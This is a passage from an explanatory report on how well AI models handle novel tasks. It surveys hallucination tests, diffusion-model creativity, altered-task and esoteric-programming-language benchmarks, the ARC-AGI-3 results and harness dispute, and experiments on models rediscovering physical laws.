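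When the test came out, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Higher accuracy did not reliably come with a lower hallucination rate. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

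The rates of leading models in the fall of 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), had the highest rate. In October the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%. The test also measures only behavior, so it can't show whether a model that guesses lacks an internal signal that its answer may be wrong or has one that doesn't affect its response. Still, the large differences between leading models suggest that frequent guessing depends on how developers train a model and is not inevitable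 in deep learning.

These findings concern missing facts, which are only one kind of novelty. The question about ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers contains no unknown name, so a feature that responds to unknown names would probably not help with it. Such a feature would probably not help either when a model mistakes an unfamiliar game for one it knows.

### How image models produce new pictures

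Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the software adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle: a network that learned this task perfectly could never produce anything new. Leaving out some scaling factors, the ideal correction to a noisy picture x is

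Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ − x)

where xᵢ is the i-th training picture and Wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of it. Each training picture pulls x toward itself. As x gets closer to one of them, that picture's probability rises and its pull gets stronger, until x becomes an exact copy. The ideal network would be the static database of Chollet's argument, and any originality has to come from a failure to reach this ideal.

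Kamb and Ganguli explain the failure by two restrictions in convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The first is locality, which means the network corrects each pixel using only the pixels around it. The second is equivariance, which means it applies the same rule to every pixel, regardless of position. With equivariance alone, the ideal correction would produce only shifted copies of training pictures. With locality as well, each small area moves toward the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any position in any picture. The result is a mosaic of patches that fit their neighbors.

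Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. If each pixel depends on the 3 × 3 square around it, the process can end in any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority color of its square. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, but a single black pixel on a white background does not. The number of pictures that meet it grows exponentially with their size, although the network was trained on only two.

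Kamb and Ganguli used this theory to calculate, without training a network, the picture that should emerge from a given sample of noise. They then compared it with what trained networks produced from the same noise. On four sets of small images, the best version of the theory typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in the pixels. They had to take one setting, the size of the area that affects each pixel, from the trained networks.

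That area shrinks to less than about five pixels across in the late stages, so distant parts of a picture develop without any information about each other. This explains why the networks sometimes generated trousers with three legs, a mistake the theory also predicted.

Kamb and Ganguli derive the pictures from the restrictions and the training data, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They also tested the theory by changing how some networks treat the edges of an image, because the usual treatment provides clues about a pixel's position. Without those clues, the networks trained on handwritten digits produced more texture and fewer recognizable digits, as the theory predicted.

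The theory fits less well when a network also has attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. It typically accounted for 77% of the variation in one such network, compared with 48% for the theory that the network only copies. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object, but the theory does not explain how. Most modern image generators use attention, so the evidence is only correlational for them.

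The mosaics are new pictures, but they are inventions only in the weak sense that Boden calls combinational creativity. A convolutional network of this kind generates candidates without checking whether any are worth keeping, and it adds nothing to its stock of patches that would make the next picture easier to produce. Its restrictions also fix in advance which mosaics are possible. Even so, these networks show that a fitted curve can produce more than it stored, since their pictures are new because the curve cannot fit the training data perfectly.

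## Familiar tasks altered so that memory does not help

Researchers can take a task a model certainly knows and change it so that the remembered answer is wrong, even without access to the model's training data. They keep the reasoning the same and change either surface details, such as the names in a question, or a convention, such as the rules of a game. If the model scores lower on the changed task, they take the drop as a sign that it relied on memory.

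### Changing the conventions

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues applied this design to 11 tasks. In one, language models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9. It also did worse on chess positions after knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and on Python code in which list indices started at 1 instead of 0. Its scores on the altered tasks were usually well above chance, so it had learned something more general than memorized answers.

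The weakness of this design is that an altered task may also be harder in itself. People who understand base 9 still make mistakes in it, because their habits come from base 10. Wu and colleagues asked separate questions to check that the models understood each new convention, which helps rule out misunderstanding but not extra difficulty.

In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter puzzles, such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", but with the alphabet scrambled. People still did well, while the models' scores fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that scrambling the alphabet had added a task the models were bad at, counting letter positions. They showed that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code coped with the puzzles.

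### Changing names, numbers and words

In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, but the strongest, such as GPT-4o, lost almost nothing. Desi Ivanova and colleagues later pointed out that many of the small drops could be due to chance, and that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

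Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more, by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost more than 15 points. When a question about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted five. The remark made the arithmetic no harder, so the models had probably learned to treat the numbers in such questions as part of the calculation.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues found a larger effect in Blocksworld, a planning problem about restacking blocks. They replaced words such as "pick up" and "stack" with unrelated ones such as "attack" and "feast", but kept the rules the same. The disguised version is no harder for conventional planning software, which ignores what the words mean. In their 2024 tests, the open model Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no model without reasoning training reached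 5% on the disguised ones.

Reasoning models reduced this gap. In the same tests, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5 on harder planning problems. When the names were meaningful, it solved about as many problems as a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names lowered its score, but by less than earlier studies had found for older models.

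### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on longer versions of a puzzle without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved it with a few disks but failed completely with more, even when the prompt included the procedure for solving it.

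The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. Alex Lawsen replied, in a comment listing the AI model Claude Opus as co-author, that the models were running out of room to write. They did well when he asked for a program that would print the moves. He also noted that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

The output limit explains only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 64,000-token limit rules out puzzles with 13 or more disks, but a 10-disk puzzle needs only about 10,000 tokens. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test in smaller stages and still saw failures at around eight disks. The models did very well on the river puzzles once the unsolvable ones were removed.

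Rare errors can account for much of the rest. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of finishing eight disks without a mistake and a 36% chance of finishing ten. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves, gave each one to separate calls of a small language model, and chose each move by a vote among the answers. Their system completed the 20-disk puzzle, more than a million moves, with no errors. The prompts contained the strategy, so this tested only execution, as did the part of Apple's test that supplied the procedure. The Tower of Hanoi is a familiar puzzle, and these results are therefore mainly evidence about reliability over long tasks.

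### Familiar problems in obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) keeps simple programming problems the same but changes the language to one of five esoteric ones, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges. All five can in principle express any program that Python can. The table gives the number of public GitHub projects tagged with each language and the best score any model achieved with any prompting method.

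| Language | How it works | Projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary programming language | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands change numbers in a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | The program runs in four directions across a grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Everything is a function applied to another function | 25 | 1.2% |
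| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and its characters are the variables | 11 | 2.5% |

The 80 problems ranged from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. The models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, and each received documentation for the language. In the esoteric languages, they solved only problems from the easiest quarter. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript.

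Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance. But Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study by Michael Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python. In-context learning seems to help more when the new material resembles something the model has already learned.

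Eight independent attempts per problem barely improved on one. Letting a model see its program's errors and revise it up to five times helped more, raising GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 from 2.5% to 11.2%. Adding a second model to comment on the errors brought no further improvement.

These languages are hard by design as well as unfamiliar. Adding two integers takes one line of Python, but in Brainfuck a cell holds only numbers from 0 to 255, input arrives one character at a time, and the tests include negative numbers and 100 + 200. The program has to convert characters into digits, keep track of signs and spread the answer over several cells. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty can't explain the collapse because AI systems solve olympiad mathematics problems, but those problems don't require long programs without named variables.

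The failures in Whitespace are better evidence of unfamiliarity. The models kept adding visible characters, which the study's interpreter rejected, even when the prompt told them to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using the same documentation and an interpreter, but the team did not test other programmers. The researchers accept that separating unfamiliarity from difficulty would require inventing a language of matched complexity and controlling how much of it a model sees in training.

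### The same problems with tools

A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to six coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in order, could save files and run programs as often as it liked, and had three chances to submit each answer. Two of the models had also taken the earlier test:

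| Language | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best prompting method | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves, though nobody had suggested this. To solve the problem of adding two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character program, which passed. In Python the agent could name each memory cell and reuse code that worked.

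When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. GPT-5.4 had solved only five in the earlier test, so running and revising programs freely helped even without Python generators.

They also tried giving the strategy to weaker agents. Written advice to use generators made almost no difference. A library of helper code, which contained no solutions, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini apparently lacked the ability to build the tools, not the idea of using them. Extra runs of the interpreter helped only agents that were already making progress.

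These results suggest that a system with frozen weights can sometimes succeed at a task far from its training data. The strongest agents generated candidate programs, tested them and kept useful pieces for later problems, which is much of what a mechanism for novelty would have to do. But they had an interpreter to check their work, and they succeeded partly by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. The languages are also public, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that they were absent from the training data.

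Good results in a familiar language did not guarantee good results in the four esoteric ones. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real problems in Python projects, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%. Averaged over the esoteric languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 11.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 99.7%.

### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Models sometimes fail even when a task involves no obscure language or changed rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam.

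The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Most of this gap looks like a lack of reliability, since the same five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. Some drop is also unavoidable under a stricter rule. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, answers four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time. The scores also probably understate how reliable models are on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries.

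Some visual errors do reflect a missing ability. On the 2,876-item *HumanSightBench* (2026), counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as models improved overall. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models had failed the same 16% of items in all three runs. But counting things in a picture is an ordinary task, so doing it badly is not in itself evidence that models struggle with novelty.

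Memory can still cause visual errors. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo. Leading models counted correctly only about 17% of the time, and their wrong answers often matched the original image. ChatGPT made the same mistake in its early answer about steel and feathers.

### Which drops have shrunk

Newer models handle changes of wording much better, as the disguised planning problems show, and they can also follow unusual conventions. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests social behavior in everyday situations involving robots, and one part of the test states which norms apply. In 57 cases a model passed under the original norms, and in 56 of those it also passed when the norms were reversed. Following a stated norm differs from calculating in base 9, but a model that kept to its usual behavior would have failed many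 of the reversed cases.

Once GPT-5.4 could run its programs and keep its files, its drop in performance on esoteric programming languages almost disappeared, with no change to the model. For Kimi K2.5, most of the drop remained. Reliability on easy questions is also improving, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, which describes significant progress over the previous six months. Counting in images has improved least.

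In most of these tests, the prompt or documentation gives the altered rules, so a model can succeed by following instructions carefully. It does not have to discover that its usual rules no longer apply or work out the new ones, as it would in the ARC-AGI tests.

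## Benchmarks built from unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI series

Test-takers attempt the ARC-AGI tasks without being told the rules. Chollet designed the first version of the test in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation has released two more since. All three rely on ideas and abilities people have from early childhood, such as knowing that objects persist and being able to count a few things, which Chollet calls core knowledge. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. People can solve them without training, so lack of expertise is probably not why a machine fails them.

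The ARC Prize foundation keeps the tasks behind its official scores hidden because, as it explains in its testing policy, "the test taker must not know what the test will be". It publishes some tasks for practice and tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set. Those models run on outside companies' computers, so the companies have to agree not to keep the tasks. The foundation accepts that some tasks may still leak over time, which is one reason it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

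### Versions 1 and 2

The first two versions use small colored grids. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, every enclosed area might turn yellow. Chollet and colleagues report that two people tried the private tasks of version 1 and scored 97% and 98%. Version 2 came out in March 2025, and each task in its final set was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

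Version 1 was hard for language models until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Version 2 stayed hard for about another year. In December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize (2025) had tested on it, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize announced version 3 on March 25, 2026. It consists of 135 hand-designed games, each played on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. The player can press a few buttons or click on the grid, but isn't told what these actions do or what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen. A new player has to discover the bucket, the paint and the purpose of the picture by experiment.

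Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine earlier mechanics into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026), which presents a system for playing the games, reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs as well as on whether it succeeds. For each completed level, it is

min(1, (h / a)²)

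where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns nothing extra. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

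A system can therefore solve many games and still score low. One that completed every level but took three and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score only about 8%.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two untrained people finished each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, put human scores above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's own logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The lower figure is plausible because about half of the people who finish a level need more actions than the median and lose marks, and those who give up get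 nothing for the remaining levels.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

No leading model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. The table shows how scores on the semi-private games rose during 2026. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve a model's reasoning between moves and summarize long histories.

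| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Below 1% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December scores for the standard harness, taken from results the foundation released on December 4. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but a score so far above 81.2% presumably came from the adapter.

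The earliest and latest scores are not strictly comparable. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, it changed the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The budget may have changed too. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but every Astra run in its results cost more than $17,000. These differences could account for a few points at the bottom of the scale, but are unlikely to explain most of the rise from below 1% to 81.2%.

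Many other recent models still do badly on version 3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on version 2 in October 2026 but 5.8% on version 3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6% in November. Some of these low scores may come from the standard harness, but the gap between the two versions suggests that exploring a game requires abilities that the grid puzzles do not. The models that score near 100% are also deep networks with frozen weights, so frozen weights alone can't explain the failures, which matters for Chollet's argument.

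### Why the spring models failed

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, examines 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but failed to infer how the whole game worked. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one button rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another button dip the bucket in paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the bucket before dipping it to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

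The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves testing rules the game did not have. In other runs, models identified the game as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. These are cases of what Boult and colleagues call ignored novelty. Chollet's argument predicts such errors, since the models retrieved the closest familiar game and acted on it.

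A third kind of failure came after Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered, so it scored 2% for the whole game.

Opus 4.7 settled on a theory early and kept to it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. In a game based on reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider theories based on Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. It seems to have been better at generating candidates than at evaluating them, which are two of the four functions of a novelty mechanism. Opus 4.7 retained a false lesson after succeeding by luck.

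The standard test setup did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize had to use a separate one to see it. The official test may also have caused some of the failures. OpenAI later found that the test software deleted its models' private reasoning after every move, so the models had to work out again each time what kind of game they were playing.

### What Astra did differently

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, using a shorthand it invented as it played. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists three changes, in order, to mechanisms the model identified by color number. In another game it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote equations for a game about reflections. Astra's notes contain the connections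 between effects that the spring models missed, although those models had noticed the effects themselves.

Action counts are better evidence than a model's notes, because a model could write impressive notes and still play badly. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. So few actions allow little blind trial and error. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even in the games they solved.

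In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Together, these programs did much of what a novelty mechanism has to do, including evaluation. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

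Astra used its actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill. Astra needed less than the typical person who finished a level if we count only the experience it gained while playing, but what it had learned beforehand is harder to count.

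### Is preserved reasoning outside help?

People disagree about which of Astra's two scores describes its ability. The dispute began in July with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it found the low score puzzling because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's staff blamed the test software. It deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to its plans or the thinking behind them. The software also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

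OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarizes old material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for this comparison. OpenAI argues that tests should keep its models' earlier reasoning available because it trains and sells them that way.

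ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike. The harness provides all the information needed to solve a game, and the model must choose what to write down. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions.

It also has good reason to be wary of custom software. In the spring, a harness from Duke University raised a model's score to 97.1% on a known game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet's rule against test-specific harnesses would exclude one built for these games but allow OpenAI's two settings. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged in response to OpenAI's results that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". He accepts this as long as scores are published with the settings and the cost.

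Critics of the 99.9% score object mainly that many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. It adds that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. However, the adapter uses documented features that any customer can turn on.

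Preserved reasoning seems closer to ordinary memory than to outside help. The adapter contains no information about the games and keeps only what the model observed or worked out while playing. The people who set the baseline also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. Giving them the same conditions as the standard harness would mean erasing their thoughts after every move and leaving them only their notes. The higher score is therefore more informative about whether a deep learning system can adapt to a new game.

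The standard harness is still useful because it measures whether a model can tell which facts it will need later, and no system can keep everything on a long enough task. The leading models differ in this ability. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness but scores slightly below it with the adapter.

It is unclear which part of the adapter raises the score. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. At that setting the model presumably has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from how the adapter handles the game's history. Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter. Scores across all settings ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

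### Were the games still unfamiliar?

ARC Prize kept most of the games secret, but the format and 25 examples have been public since March 2026. A company could build thousands of similar games and use reinforcement learning to train its models on them. A model trained this way would have learned which kinds of mechanics are likely and how to check for them, even if it had never seen the game it was tested on.

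Something like this may already have happened with the grid puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe a new form of overfitting, in which a model does well on hidden tasks because it has learned so much about that kind of test. In one example, a version of Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's colors to refer to the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colors.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same question about version 3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained how it achieved the large gain. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better logical reasoning.

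Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games he wrote. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

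Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower overall score. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less. Their exchange concerned a model that scored 30.2%, and we can't infer from it whether the systems now close to 100% would do equally well on games of a different design.

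ARC Prize itself checks for training on the public games by comparing a model's scores on the public and hidden games. It considers the public games of version 3 harder, so a model that scores higher on them may have trained on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. This is weak evidence of such training, because the foundation accepts a gap of up to 15 points between the two sets when it verifies outside entries.

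How much such training would weaken the result depends on what the model learned. If it learned how to explore, by trying each button, forming a theory and checking it, it applied a general skill to games it had not seen. If it mainly learned mechanics that game designers tend to use, the hidden games are new arrangements of familiar parts. Success at those would be closer to local generalization on Chollet's scale, since the developers would have anticipated the variation and trained for it. But Chollet also believes that people handle almost all novelty by rearranging familiar elements, so he could not dismiss the result just because the games do the same.

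The scores also cast some doubt on a claim in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that reasoning models are reliable only where the base model has good knowledge of the domain and the domain gives exact feedback. The games give little feedback beyond the next picture and the current level number. Either the claim is too strong, or base models had gained good knowledge of games of this kind within six months.

Evidence from other games would help settle the question. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and much has been written about the original. A stronger test would run each model only once, on a format that no AI developer had seen.

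### ARC-AGI-4

When ARC Prize launched version 3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and no element of chance, and each has a definite goal, unlike most problems outside a game. They also test only adaptation, because the player succeeds by finding out how the game works, which its designer already knows.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It is meant to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas, not only the use of known ones. Such a test is harder to score than a game, where the designers can count completed levels and actions. A good new idea may be one they never thought of, so they need a way to recognize its value without having the answer in advance.

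## Experiments on producing new ideas

One way to test invention is to withhold a idea known to be valuable from a model and see whether the model finds it. Another is to let a model propose ideas freely and have people, software or another model rate them. Raters can score ideas for distance from existing ideas, surprise or usefulness, and an idea may score high on one and low on another.

### Orbits without gravity

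Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could repeat the step from Johannes Kepler to Isaac Newton. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits. Newton explained them with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

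They then trained the model a little more, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if the model had already represented gravity, but it predicted the forces poorly. When software searched for a formula to fit these predictions, it found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each part of the data.

Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves tended to group positions more by which moves were legal next than by the full arrangement of the pieces. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict a plausible next move, just as a patchwork of local rules is enough to predict an orbit. Of the four functions of a novelty mechanism, evaluation is the most clearly missing here, because the training measured only prediction errors and so did little to favor a single law.

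Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started every bin with its own random list of numbers, so neighboring positions began with unrelated representations. Training only partly corrected this, and a circular orbit still appeared as four blurred clouds in the network's internal map of space. A network needs to work out distances accurately to recover a law that depends on the square of the distance.

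Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back the network could look. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued it, much as Kepler might have. With a very short history, it developed an internal representation of the force. A standard approximation for a planet's motion shows why:

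x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here x(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt is a short interval and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, to predict the next one.

The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newton's force if its built-in assumptions suit the problem. The three assumptions are general and contain little information about gravity. But Liu and colleagues knew which theory they wanted the network to find, and they did part of the discovery themselves by choosing assumptions that lead to it.

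### Laws of physics that nobody has published

Large language models are trained on text about Newton's law, so researchers have to alter the law to test whether a model can discover it. NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, has 324 tasks that alter real laws from 12 areas of physics, for example by making a force weaken with a different power of distance. The model chooses its own experiments and has to recover the hidden equation (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026).

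*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes two ways to score the result. Symbolic accuracy is the share of tasks in which the submitted equation is equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants. The other score is a prediction error over 5,000 new inputs:

√[(1/N) Σ (log(ŷᵢ + 1) − log(yᵢ + 1))²]

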